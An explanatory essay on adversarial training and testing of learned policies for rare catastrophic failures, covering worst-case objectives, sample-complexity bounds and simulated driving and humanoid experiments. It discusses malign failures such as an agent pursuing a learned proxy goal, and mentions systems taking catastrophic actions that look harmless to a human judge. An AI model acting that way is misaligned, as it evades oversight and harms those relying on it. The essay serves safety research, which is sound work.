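# Adversarial training for learned policies outside their training distribution, and what it costs

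## Policies, distributions and adversaries

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning system more reliable. An adversary searches for situations in which the system fails, and the developers then train the system on those situations. The adversary may be a person, a program or a second trained model. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers and later applied it to simulated robots, game-playing programs and language models. They use it mainly for situations that are rare or absent in ordinary training. A naive search for such situations can take more computation than the original training.

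In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After just under 300,000 practice attempts, the typical trained version fell about once in 110,000 further attempts. The humanoid's *policy* is the learned rule that turns what it senses into movements. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting pose to the end. The *training distribution* is the fixed distribution of starting poses, meaning which poses occur and how often. The *failure probability* is the chance of a fall from a pose drawn at random from this distribution, here about 1 in 110,000. A *catastrophe* is a failure so bad that it must not happen even once, and a simulated fall is only a stand-in for one.

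### What an average leaves out

If the humanoid scores 1 for each episode in which it stays upright and 0 for each episode in which it falls, its average score is about 0.99999, compared with 1 for a policy that never falls. A test of 1,000 episodes would show no falls about 99% of the time.

How much a rare failure matters depends on how much harm it does. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. Any policy that crashes more often than once in 100 million miles is then worse than not driving at all, however well it drives the rest of the time. Rare failures also matter more when a system is widely used. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with a billion users running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures. In *Forecasting Rare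 Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model can give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information somewhere in billions of requests.

One response is to measure the worst part of the distribution directly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when losses have a long tail, researchers should report the tail. A common measure is conditional value-at-risk, the average return over a chosen worst fraction of runs. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) uses a related measure, a weighted average over the quantiles of a language-model agent's total safety cost across a workflow.

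These measures are less useful when failures are very rare. The humanoid falls in far less than 1% of its episodes, so even the worst 1% are nearly all successes, and their average is still about 0.999. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives the general rule that once imperfect runs are rarer than the chosen tail fraction, the tail average moves with the ordinary average.

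Rare situations carry some weight in an average, but *off-distribution* situations, which training never or very rarely presented, carry almost none. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrate the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with a cleaning robot that learns on factory floors that harsh chemicals work well, then uses them in an office. In another example, the robot has never seen a pet and tries to wash one in the office with soap. They add that such systems are often confident when they are wrong, and report seeing this in speech recognisers that were trained on clean recordings and then used on noisy ones.

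A partial statistical fix is to reweight each training example by how much more often it will occur in deployment than in training. This assumes that the correct answer for a given input is the same in both settings, which Amodei and colleagues call untestable. The weights also have very large or infinite variance unless the two distributions are close. Reweighting also can't make up for inputs that are missing from the training data, such as pets.

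### Benign and malign failures

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a failure *benign* when a system meets a situation it cannot handle and does badly, and *malign* when the system continues to behave competently but toward an unintended goal. The humanoid's fall is benign, and the washing of the pet probably is too. A benign failure can still be disastrous if the system is in charge of something dangerous, and an attacker can exploit it. Malign failures, unlike benign ones, push steadily in one direction.

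The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a harmless experiment that shows the malign pattern. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and navigated to the old location. The agent could still navigate well, but it had learned a *proxy goal*, one that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but not in some others.

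Christiano thinks eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible, but he is more hopeful about eliminating malign ones. He argues that training builds competence only in the parts of a model that are active during training. A malign failure requires competence, so whatever produces it must have been active on the training distribution, where someone might detect it. The argument is tentative, and the line between the two kinds of failure can blur. For example, a system might make a small error in predicting a person's preferences, then search hard for the strategy that best satisfies the mistaken prediction, and so pursue the wrong goal competently.

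*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a more recent attempt at measurement, splits a model's error into bias squared plus variance. It treats bias as consistent pursuit of a wrong goal and variance as inconsistent behaviour, closer to an industrial accident. These categories match Christiano's terms only loosely. If a humanoid falls every time it starts from a particular pose, its error is consistent and so counts as bias, even though the cause is incompetence rather than a wrong goal.

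Clumsy failures tend to occur near one another, so finding one can help an adversary find others. A malign failure may depend on a single condition, and an adversary that cannot produce that condition will never find the failure.

### The basic loop

Adversarial training repeats four steps.

1. The adversary picks a situation, such as a starting pose, a road layout or a prompt.
2. The policy runs once in that situation, and a *catastrophe oracle* decides whether the run was catastrophic. The oracle can be a person, a simulator or another model. One run with its judgement is one *agent evaluation*.
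3. If the run was catastrophic, the developers add it to the policy's training data, with a penalty or with the correct behaviour attached, and retrain. If the adversary is itself a learning system, it receives a reward for the same run.
4. The adversary searches again, now against the updated policy.

The last step is needed because retraining moves the policy's weak points, so its old failures are a poor guide to new ones. A simple rule is to end the loop after the adversary fails a fixed number of times in a row. The developers then hope that if this adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, real-world conditions cannot either, but that depends on how good the adversary is at finding failures.

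The oracle should mark a run as catastrophic only if the policy made a bad decision in a situation it could reasonably have been expected to handle. Some environments end in disaster whatever the policy does. An unconstrained adversary will find these quickly, but the policy can learn nothing from them.

### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the lowest average cost over the training distribution. Adversarial training replaces the average with a worst case. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write it as

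$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ J(\pi, \delta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\delta$ is one change to the situation, $\Delta$ is the set of changes open to the adversary, and $J(\pi,\delta)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ under change $\delta$. In the inner part of the formula, the adversary searches for the change that gives a fixed policy its highest expected cost. In the outer part, training searches for the policy whose highest expected cost is lowest. Many robotics papers use an equivalent formula with rewards, which the policy maximises and the adversary minimises.

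In practice nobody computes the inner maximum. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, note that exhaustive search over a modern system's inputs is intractable, so training uses a limited search instead. This search can underestimate the worst case but not overestimate it, because the worst case is at least as bad as any failure the search finds. It could be much worse than the search suggests, even if the search finds no failures.

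The choice of $\Delta$ also matters a great deal. If the set is small, the policy is robust to very little. If it is very large, the policy has to do equally well in every conceivable environment, and Schott and colleagues observe that training then tends towards a useless policy that picks all actions with equal probability. The formula doesn't determine which situations are worth preparing for, so someone has to decide.

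### History: from image classifiers to policies

The method grew out of research on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that an optimiser could make a classifier mislabel almost any image by changing the pixels imperceptibly. They described these *adversarial examples* as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. In one comparison on handwritten digits, the classifier still got about half right under random noise that made them barely readable, but none under optimised changes about sixteen times smaller. They also tried an early version of the loop, mixing a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training set, but their search was too slow for extensive use.

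*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a way to find adversarial images with little computation. The method computes how the loss responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss, all in a single step. Training on these images cut a digit classifier's error on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the classifier was instead trained on random noise of the same size, the error stayed between 86% and 90%. This is good evidence that the improvement came from searching for harmful changes rather than from adding variety to the training data. The adversarially trained classifier was still only partly robust, since it misclassified more than one in six adversarial images and assigned high confidence to its mistakes.

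Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger search of many small steps and stated the goal formally. For a training set of $n$ images it comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i \in S}\ \ell_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $x_i$ for one image and $y_i$ for its correct label. $S$ is the set of permitted pixel changes, $\delta_i$ is the change made to that image, and $\ell_{\theta}$ is the network's loss. The maximum is taken for each image and the results are still averaged, so training prepares the classifier for the worst permitted change to each image but gives a rare kind of image no more weight than before. Their best networks were 89% accurate on digits and 46% accurate on small colour photographs under the strongest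 attacks they tried.

In the same year, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) extended the single-step search to policies, applying it to the screen images that Atari-playing policies receive. In many cases, a change too small to survive conversion to an 8-bit image cut the policy's score by at least half. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) made training a zero-sum game, in which a second player acts in the same environment and gains exactly what the policy loses. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from this game.

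### What the adversary may change

Search spaces differ in how far they extend beyond the training distribution. The most conservative option is to let the adversary choose only the starting state. Uesato and colleagues limited theirs to starting conditions that could have occurred in training, so any failure it finds is a rare event within the training distribution.

Changes to *observations* alter only what the policy perceives. An altered image looks the same to a person, but a camera would be unlikely to produce it, so it is off-distribution only in a strict sense. Changes to *forces*, and to other physics such as friction or mass, go further because they alter what happens next and therefore the rest of the episode. How far they go depends on the limits the developers set. Developers usually make these changes to cover the gap between a simulator and real hardware.

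An adversary can also design whole environments, which may be unlike any seen in training. Unwinnable environments then become a serious problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) drops the strict zero-sum rule so that the adversary produces hard but solvable environments. Another approach scores the adversary by *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's return.

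In a game, the adversary controls an *opponent's moves*. The rules stay fixed and every move is legal, but the moves may lead to positions that the policy never met in training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes even superhuman game programs as highly vulnerable.

*Text* has the least definite boundary, since a prompt can be anything from an everyday request to a string no user would type. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a language task in which the system had to avoid injuries. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same harmless prompt can produce a safe answer a million times and then a bad one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* therefore holds the prompt fixed and searches over possible continuations.

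The choice of attacks used in training matters. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial training struggles to fix failures that differ from those attacks. For example, training a policy against altered pixels is unlikely to help it much when it encounters an unexpected office pet.

### What there is to pay for

Search effort is measured in agent evaluations. An evaluation may take seconds of computing in a simulator. With a real car it requires a vehicle, a road and a test driver, and with a language-model agent it requires several calls to the model.

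*Oracle judgements* are a separate requirement, and they tend to take more work as the search space widens. When the adversary may change pixels only imperceptibly, the correct label is that of the original image, so no new judgement is needed. A simulator can check the height of the humanoid's head. Once the adversary may write any text, someone has to read the result. A capable system might also take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge, who would then need AI assistance. *Human time* goes into judging and into any searching that people do. *Computation* is needed to run and train the adversary, to retrain the policy, and sometimes to support a larger policy. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

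Finding a failure can take little work, because the adversary can search only the region where failure seems most likely. Removing a failure requires retraining, and the policy can learn to handle the exact cases it was shown while keeping the underlying weakness. A developer who then retests only those cases will miss the weakness.

*Showing that few failures remain* is the most demanding of the three. With random testing, a developer needs at least $1/\epsilon$ episodes to be confident that the failure probability is below $\epsilon$. A targeted search can reduce that number, provided the developer corrects for testing difficult situations more often than they occur. The correction works only if the search covers every important kind of failure. If it misses one, the estimate becomes erratic and, with a limited number of runs, will often be too low. All of this assumes that situations come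 from a stated distribution. For situations outside any such distribution, there is no failure probability to estimate, and a developer can report only how hard the adversary searched and what it found.

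## Theory: how many evaluations a guarantee would need

### Random testing

The simplest way to show that a policy rarely fails is to run it on many situations drawn at random from the stated distribution. If the policy fails with probability $\epsilon$ on each draw, and the draws are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ episodes is

$$(1-\epsilon)^n \approx e^{-\epsilon n}$$

For 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $\epsilon$, a policy that fails at rate $\epsilon$ must have at most a 5% chance of passing the whole test. That requires $n \geq \ln(20)/\epsilon$, or about $3/\epsilon$, episodes without a failure. A test of $1/\epsilon$ episodes is much weaker, since the same policy would pass it about 37% of the time.

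The simulated humanoid, with $\epsilon$ = 1/110,000, would have to complete about 330,000 episodes without a fall to pass the test, slightly more than it had for training. The imagined car company, which needs fewer than one crash in 100 million miles, would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash. One car averaging 30 miles an hour would take more than 1,100 years to drive that far.

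A policy that only just meets the standard will nearly always fail this test. To pass 95% of the time, a policy must have a true failure probability almost sixty times lower than $\epsilon$. A longer test can allow a few failures and still give the same confidence. It takes about $4.7/\epsilon$ episodes to allow one failure and $6.3/\epsilon$ to allow two.

The count of evaluations also restarts whenever the policy changes, and adversarial training changes the policy after every failure. If a developer retrains and retests until some version passes, that pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt. For example, if a policy that fails at rate $\epsilon$ has a 5% chance of passing the test, fourteen successive versions that all fail at that rate have about a 51% chance of producing at least one pass.

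Limiting the risk of catastrophe takes even more test episodes. Suppose a policy will run $M$ times in deployment, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of any catastrophe across those runs. Then $\epsilon$ has to be about $0.05/M$, and the test takes about $60M$ episodes, sixty times as many as in deployment. That is practical only if test episodes take far fewer resources than real ones.

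### Searching every environment

In 2016 Christiano set out a model in which an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes without waiting for them to happen by chance. Each of the agent's episodes yields a transcript of its observations and actions, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, a catastrophe oracle can judge any transcript, even one that no real episode produced, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world. During a real episode the agent has no time to consult the oracle, and one catastrophic transcript counts as total failure. Christiano scores a learning algorithm on its probability of catastrophic failure and on the reward it earns if no catastrophe occurs, which should match that of the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

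The model assumes that such a policy exists, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this is a fairly strong assumption, because it requires either a limit on what the environment can do or an oracle that judges decisions as well as outcomes. Shah also noted that such an oracle guards only against catastrophes the agent could have foreseen.

Given unlimited use of the oracle, Christiano's solution is to "harden" the agent before each real episode:

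1. Search over all possible environments, running the agent in each one.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.

The procedure ends when a full search finds nothing. If the agent is a competent learner, the number of corrections is at most the time it needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of real episodes. For example, if learning such a policy takes 10,000 steps and there are 1,000 real episodes, the agent needs at most 11,000 corrections.

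The corrections are practical to make, but the search for catastrophes is not practical, because the number of possible environments grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If an episode has 50 steps and the agent can observe one of two things at each step, there are $2^{50}$ possible sequences of observations, about a million billion. At a million runs a second, one full search would take about 36 years. A search can stop early if it finds a catastrophe, but the final search has to cover every case, and the agent needs at least one full search before every real episode.

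### A game in place of the search

Christiano's tractable version replaces the full search with a trained adversary. The agent and the adversary alternate moves, with the adversary acting as the environment. The adversary wins if the resulting transcript is catastrophic.

Before each real episode, they play this game up to $N$ times. If the adversary loses, it receives a reward of −1 and the game counts as clean. If it wins, it receives +1, the agent receives −1 for the same transcript, and the count of clean games returns to zero. The real episode starts only after $N$ clean games in a row.

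The total cost is easy to bound. Each of $T$ real episodes needs one unbroken run of $N$ clean games, which makes $NT$ games. Each catastrophe the adversary finds wastes at most $N-1$ clean games before it, plus the losing game itself. With $K$ catastrophes in all, the total is at most

$$NT + NK = N(T+K)$$

With $N$ = 300, 1,000 real episodes and 50 catastrophes, there are at most 315,000 games, each of which is one agent evaluation. If the oracle is a person who takes a minute per transcript, judging alone would take 5,250 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. The formula doesn't determine how large $K$ will be. Christiano acknowledges that training might converge slowly or never, though he thinks this is less likely to be fatal than the difficulty of the search.

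By the rule for random testing, 300 clean games give 95% confidence that this adversary wins less than about 1% of its games against this policy. That overstates the confidence, because the procedure continues until it gets a clean run. A policy that never improved and kept losing 1% of its games would still produce 300 clean games in a row after about 1,900 games on average. The adversary also learns as it plays, so its win rate may be higher in the next 300 games.

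The adversary's win rate also differs from the real-world failure rate. If a policy fails once in a million real episodes, an adversary that makes failures 10,000 times more common could win 1% of its games. Importance sampling, which corrects for testing difficult situations more often than they occur, can sometimes convert one rate into the other, but not for situations that the adversary never tries or cannot construct.

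### A guess with a grain of truth

*Online learning 2 bandit learning with catastrophes*, which describes an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, states precisely how good the adversary has to be in a simplified problem. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the result. Here each arm is a candidate policy. The learner first explores in a phase where catastrophes do no harm, because they happen in simulation or a human overseer merely evaluates them. It then has to commit to one policy for deployment.

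The payoff of policy $i$ in situation $x$ is its reward minus a penalty for catastrophic risk:

$$M(x,i) = R(x,i) - \frac{C(x,i)}{\tau}$$

The reward $R$ is at most $b$, and $C$ is the risk of catastrophe. The risk tolerance $\tau$ sets the exchange rate between them and may be extremely small, so a single catastrophe can cost as much as $1/\tau$. Suppose there are $m$ policies, and the learner wants to come within $g$ of the best average payoff, with at most a probability $\beta$ of missing that target. A standard bandit algorithm that samples from the deployment distribution then needs

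$$n = \Theta\!\left(\frac{m\,(b+1/\tau)^2\,\ln(1/\beta)}{g^2}\right)$$

evaluations, where $\Theta$ means "in proportion to". The trouble is the $1/\tau$, which comes from the huge range of possible payoffs.

Taylor's idea is to give the learner a guess about where each policy's catastrophes lie. Let $q_i$ be the true distribution of situations in which policy $i$ causes a catastrophe, and $\hat q_i$ the guess. The guess contains a "grain of truth" if, for every situation,

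$$\hat q_i(x) \geq \frac{q_i(x)}{a}$$

for some known constant $a$. In other words, the guess may give too little weight to a dangerous situation, but never by more than a factor of $a$. The learner measures risk on situations drawn from the guess, reweights the results, and caps the penalty at $a(g+b)$. The number of evaluations becomes

$$n = \Theta\!\left(\frac{m\,(b+a(g+b))^2\,\ln(1/\beta)}{g^2}\right)$$

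The squared term now depends on the quality of the guess instead of the risk tolerance. With $b = 1$, $g = 0.1$, $a = 100$ and $\tau = 10^{-8}$, it falls from about $10^{16}$ to about 12,000.

Even with the penalty capped, a dangerous policy can't score close to the best, because the proof assumes that at least one candidate policy carries no catastrophic risk. That safe policy's payoff is at least zero, so any policy within $g$ of the best has a capped payoff above $-g$. The average capped penalty of such a policy is therefore less than $g+b$, and the grain of truth ensures that a capped penalty this small equals the true penalty.

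In the comments on *Online Learning 2*, a reader who was evidently Christiano objected that the learner could reach much the same conclusion more simply, by repeatedly testing one policy on situations drawn from the guess. He suspected that the number of evaluations should then grow in proportion to $a$ rather than $a^2$. The reply agreed that the square was almost certainly unnecessary, but defended the more complicated algorithm because it is designed to achieve a chosen trade-off between reward and risk, while repeated testing is designed to prevent all catastrophes.

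The simpler method shows how much the assumption helps. Suppose every run either is a catastrophe or isn't. If a policy has any catastrophes, a situation drawn from the guess will cause one with probability at least $1/a$, so about $3a$ clean draws give 95% confidence that the policy has none. With $a = 100$, that is 300 draws, the same number as in the game above. Those 300 clean games showed only that one adversary wins less than about 1% of the time. If the developer also knows that the adversary's choices contain a grain of truth with $a = 100$, the same games are evidence that no catastrophes remain.

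The number of evaluations then depends on $a$. A developer who uses the deployment distribution as the guess gets $a = 1/\epsilon$ for a policy that fails with probability $\epsilon$, and again needs $3/\epsilon$ evaluations. A developer with no idea where the catastrophes lie can spread the guess evenly over all possible situations, but then $a$ can be as large as the number of situations, which requires as many evaluations as an exhaustive search. If the guess gives zero weight to even one real catastrophe, no value of $a$ works. According to the post, a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and every situation may be very difficult to find. In adversarial training, the guess would also have to remain good after each round of retraining.

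The exploration phase is another strong assumption, since it ends before any real danger begins. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* drops the separate phase. An adversary chooses the rewards and risks at each step, and the learner decides as it goes which steps to use for harmless exploration. Over $T$ steps, both the number of exploration steps and the total shortfall in payoff grow roughly as $T^{5/6}$, whatever the risk tolerance. Ignoring constants, exploration takes a tenth of the first million steps and a hundredth of the first trillion. The learner still needs estimates of how often to check each policy for catastrophes. No estimate can be too low, and their sum can be too high by at most a constant factor. The learner also needs a policy that is always safe, which a system that can stay still may have but a car in moving traffic doesn't.

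Most of the theory no longer applies if harmless exploration is impossible. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that nearly all work on sequential decisions assumes every error is recoverable, and that standard bandit algorithms may do irreparable damage when this is false. Their model lets a cautious learner abstain. Other models let the learner ask a human mentor, but in general a learner that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate will almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

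### The Nth failure

Christiano returned to the problem in 2018 and was more worried about the search. He argued that however hard developers test, the adversary will probably miss some failures. As an illustration, he supposed that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. The tenth would then take 17 minutes, the twentieth 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. A thousand times as much computing power would find only about ten more failures.

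The real world is many times more complex than any training procedure. Suppose that deployment runs through a billion times as many situations per second as the adversary can, and that each failure is as likely to turn up in a real situation as in a searched one. If each new kind of failure takes twice as long to find as the last, deployment will uncover about thirty more kinds than the search in the same time. The doubling is only a supposition, and Christiano offered no measurements for it. If later failures were only slightly harder to find than earlier ones, the gap would be much easier to close.

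He suggested several ways to make the adversary's job easier. Interpretability tools, which partly reveal what a network is computing, could direct the adversary to likely failures. They could also widen the definition of success, so that the adversary wins if it gets the policy to "think" in a way that would lead to catastrophe under other conditions. Developers could also make the policy's inputs easier to fake, or strengthen the adversary through amplification, Christiano's term for making an overseer more capable with AI assistance.

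Another suggestion is to let the adversary control some of the policy's internal computation directly, so that it doesn't have to find an input that produces the same effect. Casper and colleagues' latent adversarial training is a later example. It is hard to decide how much control to allow. The adversary needs enough to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but with too much it can cause a catastrophe in any policy, however safe.

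Christiano also hoped to combine adversarial training with verification, which means trying to prove that no input makes the system behave badly. The simplest proof checks every possible input one by one, and is exponentially long. A good proof system might allow a shorter one. But verification is very hard for networks that compute anything interesting, and someone has to specify what counts as behaving badly.

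Shah doubted that these methods would give guarantees with an acceptable number of evaluations. An adversary with enough extra information might find every important failure, but it would be very hard to know that it had. For verification, Shah's intuition was that a worst-case guarantee needs orders of magnitude more queries to the model, or to the specification of acceptable behaviour, than training does, and that the ratio would be higher in more complex environments. Shah thought this intuition was weaker if the training distribution already covers everything the environment can do, mainly because training itself then needs so many queries.

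Christiano replied that this wasn't clear in general. Some properties are easy to satisfy, meaning that any model has a close neighbour that satisfies them. If the desired behaviour is hard and uses nearly all of the model's capacity, verifying an easy property might add little work. For instance, keeping a robot arm below a certain speed is probably much easier than teaching it to assemble an engine. Shah agreed that the intuition doesn't always hold and so isn't a clear obstruction.

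For random testing, at least, the ratio of testing episodes to training episodes depends mainly on the standard of safety. Certifying the humanoid at one fall in 110,000 takes about as many episodes as training it did, while certifying it at one in 100 million would take about a thousand times as many. Christiano's reply applies to properties that a proof can exploit, and it remains open how many of the catastrophes people worry about involve such properties. A rule like "never exceed this speed" seems a much better candidate for proof than "never mislead the user".

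### Lower bounds from robust reinforcement learning

Lower bounds are a more formal check on these intuitions because they apply to every learning algorithm. Many come from robust reinforcement learning, where a learner collects data from one environment and must find the policy with the best worst-case return over a set of similar environments.

Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, prove a bound that depends directly on rarity. Their set contains every environment whose transition probabilities lie within a distance $d$ of the original's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. On this measure, making an outcome of probability $p$ certain takes a distance of $\log(1/p)$. Let $p$ be the probability of the rarest possible transition. If $d$ is at least $\log(1/p)$, the worst environment in the set can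 make any possible transition certain, and the policy has to prepare for the worst path that has any chance of occurring. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, any algorithm then needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{S A}{p}$$

sampled transitions. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and a rarest transition of one in a million, that is about 10 billion. As in random testing, the cost is inversely proportional to the probability of the rare event, because the learner cannot prepare for a transition it has never seen.

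This bound assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and a simulator that the learner can start from any state. Without such a simulator, the problem can be much harder. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that can only play through the training environment from the beginning. The amount of training it needs grows with the largest ratio between how often a state comes up in deployment and how often it comes up in training. If nothing limits this ratio, some problems take exponentially long to learn. An adversary that can choose starting states avoids part of this difficulty, because it can put the policy directly into situations that ordinary play would almost never reach.

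The cost is highest when the environment can change its rules from one episode to the next. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, consider $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions at each step. An opponent who knows the learner's algorithm fixes the rules and losses of every episode in advance. The learner sees only the states it passes through and the losses it incurs. For any algorithm, there are choices of rules under which its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed policy by at least

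$$\frac{\sqrt{(SA)^H\,T}}{128}$$

provided that $T$ is greater than $4(SA)^H \log T$. With fewer episodes, the excess loss grows almost in proportion to $T$, so the learner has made little progress. For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, $(SA)^H$ is about $10^{16}$. The paper also gives an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, so the exponential growth in $H$ is unavoidable in this setting.

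The proof uses environments in which only one path leads to a good ending, and the path differs between episodes. Exploring one path gives the learner little information about the others. Real failures are often related, and a neural network can carry over what it learns from one situation to a similar one, so the bound is a poor estimate of how many evaluations it would take to train a robot. The bound is relevant to guarantees, because a developer who wants one from a feasible number of evaluations has to assume some structure in the environment, and the guarantee fails if that assumption is wrong.

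With suitable restrictions on the set of environments, robustness need not require extra samples. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a lower bound that includes extra samples for robustness, but contrasts it with a result for a different objective, discounted reward, where learning a robust policy can take fewer samples than learning an ordinary one under the same fixed limit on how far the environment can change at each point.

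## Simulated driving and walking: the cost of finding rare failures

In theory, a good predictor of where a policy fails can replace most random tests. Uesato and colleagues built one from the policy's training record and measured how many agent evaluations it saved in two simulators.

In the first simulator, a policy drives a car around an empty racing track, and any collision with a wall counts as a failure. Each episode has a new track, defined by twelve numbers that set the positions and curvatures of points along it. In the second, a policy controls a humanoid and fails if the humanoid's head drops below 0.7 metres. The starting poses come from a set of about 60 million poses that another trained policy passed through without falling afterwards. It is therefore possible to stay upright from any of them, so a fall is the tested policy's mistake.

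### Learning from weaker versions

The humanoid falls too rarely for the obvious method of learning where a policy fails, which is to run it many times and train a classifier on the results. 300,000 episodes would include only about three falls for the classifier to learn from.

Uesato and colleagues used data from earlier versions of the same policy, which failed much more often. For each training episode, they recorded whether the policy failed, along with the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the policy was adding to its actions to explore. They discarded the earliest episodes, in which failures were very frequent, and kept the last 150,000 for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. They then trained a small neural network to predict failure from the other three variables. This *failure predictor* requires no extra agent evaluations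 if the developer has kept the training records.

A simplified case shows why old failures are useful. Suppose the chance of failure is a product,

$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

where $g(x)$ is the difficulty of starting condition $x$ and $h(\theta)$ is the weakness of version $\theta$ of the policy. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it provides examples for learning $g$ 1,000 times faster. The network may badly misjudge $h$ for the final version, but that multiplies every rating by the same factor and leaves the ranking of starting conditions unchanged. A search for failures needs only the ranking.

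Real policies don't divide up this neatly, and the method works only if late failures resemble early ones. If a policy develops a weakness near the end of training, the records will contain few or no examples of it. For the humanoid, the researchers used a network that compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones on record and gives the pose a higher rating if none is close. This helps with unfamiliar poses, but not with a familiar pose that has only recently become dangerous.

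### Finding one failure

The search repeats three steps until the policy fails:

1. Draw a batch of starting conditions from the training distribution, 1,000 for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid.
2. Rate each one with the failure predictor.
3. Run the policy once from the starting condition with the highest rating.

Drawing a new batch of starting conditions each time prevents the search from getting stuck on one that the predictor has wrongly rated as dangerous. If the predictor were perfect, the best strategy would be to run the most dangerous starting condition repeatedly.

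The researchers tested five policies in each simulator. The table gives the median number of episodes to the first failure and the expected time in the median case.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes per policy | about 270,000 | just under 300,000 |
| Episodes to a first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to a first failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time to a first failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
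| Time to a first failure, guided search, including training the predictor | about 6 minutes | about 76 minutes |

For the humanoid, the guided search uses about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing but is only 61 times faster, because training the predictor takes 70 of its 76 minutes. For driving, it uses 198 times fewer episodes and is 27 times faster.

The size of the batch limits how much the search can save. Choosing one starting condition out of $n$ can raise the chance of failure at most $n$-fold, because the chosen condition can't be more likely to fail than the batch is to contain a failure. For the humanoid the limit is 10,000-fold, and the search achieved nearly a third of that. Making the batches ten times larger lowered the median to 3 episodes for driving and 11 for the humanoid, while making them ten times smaller raised it to 23 and 173.

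If failures become ten times rarer, a developer can compensate with batches ten times larger, provided the predictor still ranks starting conditions well. This takes more searching, but most of the increase is in the predictor's ratings rather than in agent evaluations. Finding one humanoid fall took about 330,000 ratings, three times the number of episodes that random testing needed, but a rating takes far less computation than a simulated episode. The saving would be greater if each episode required a real car and a test driver.

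Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which replays the starting conditions that caused failures in training, beginning with the most recent. It needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a humanoid failure, while random testing needed eleven times as many. But one of the five humanoid policies had learned to handle all its recorded failures and still fell from other poses, so the replay search found nothing and had to switch to random testing.

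### Estimating the risk

A developer who tests mainly dangerous starting conditions can still estimate the failure probability by importance sampling, which gives each failure a weight:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

Here $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the estimated failure probability and $n$ is the number of episodes. $P(x_t)$ is the probability of starting condition $x_t$ in the training distribution, and $Q(x_t)$ is its probability in the test. The outcome $c_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

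For example, suppose that 1% of tracks have sharp bends, and that a car crashes on one in 100 of those and never on the others. Its failure probability is 1 in 10,000, so it would probably not crash in 1,000 random episodes. If a tester instead draws half of the 1,000 tracks from those with sharp bends, the car should crash about five times. Sharp bends are now 50 times as common as usual, so each crash counts as one-fiftieth of a crash. The estimate is $5 \times \frac{1}{50} \div 1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true failure probability.

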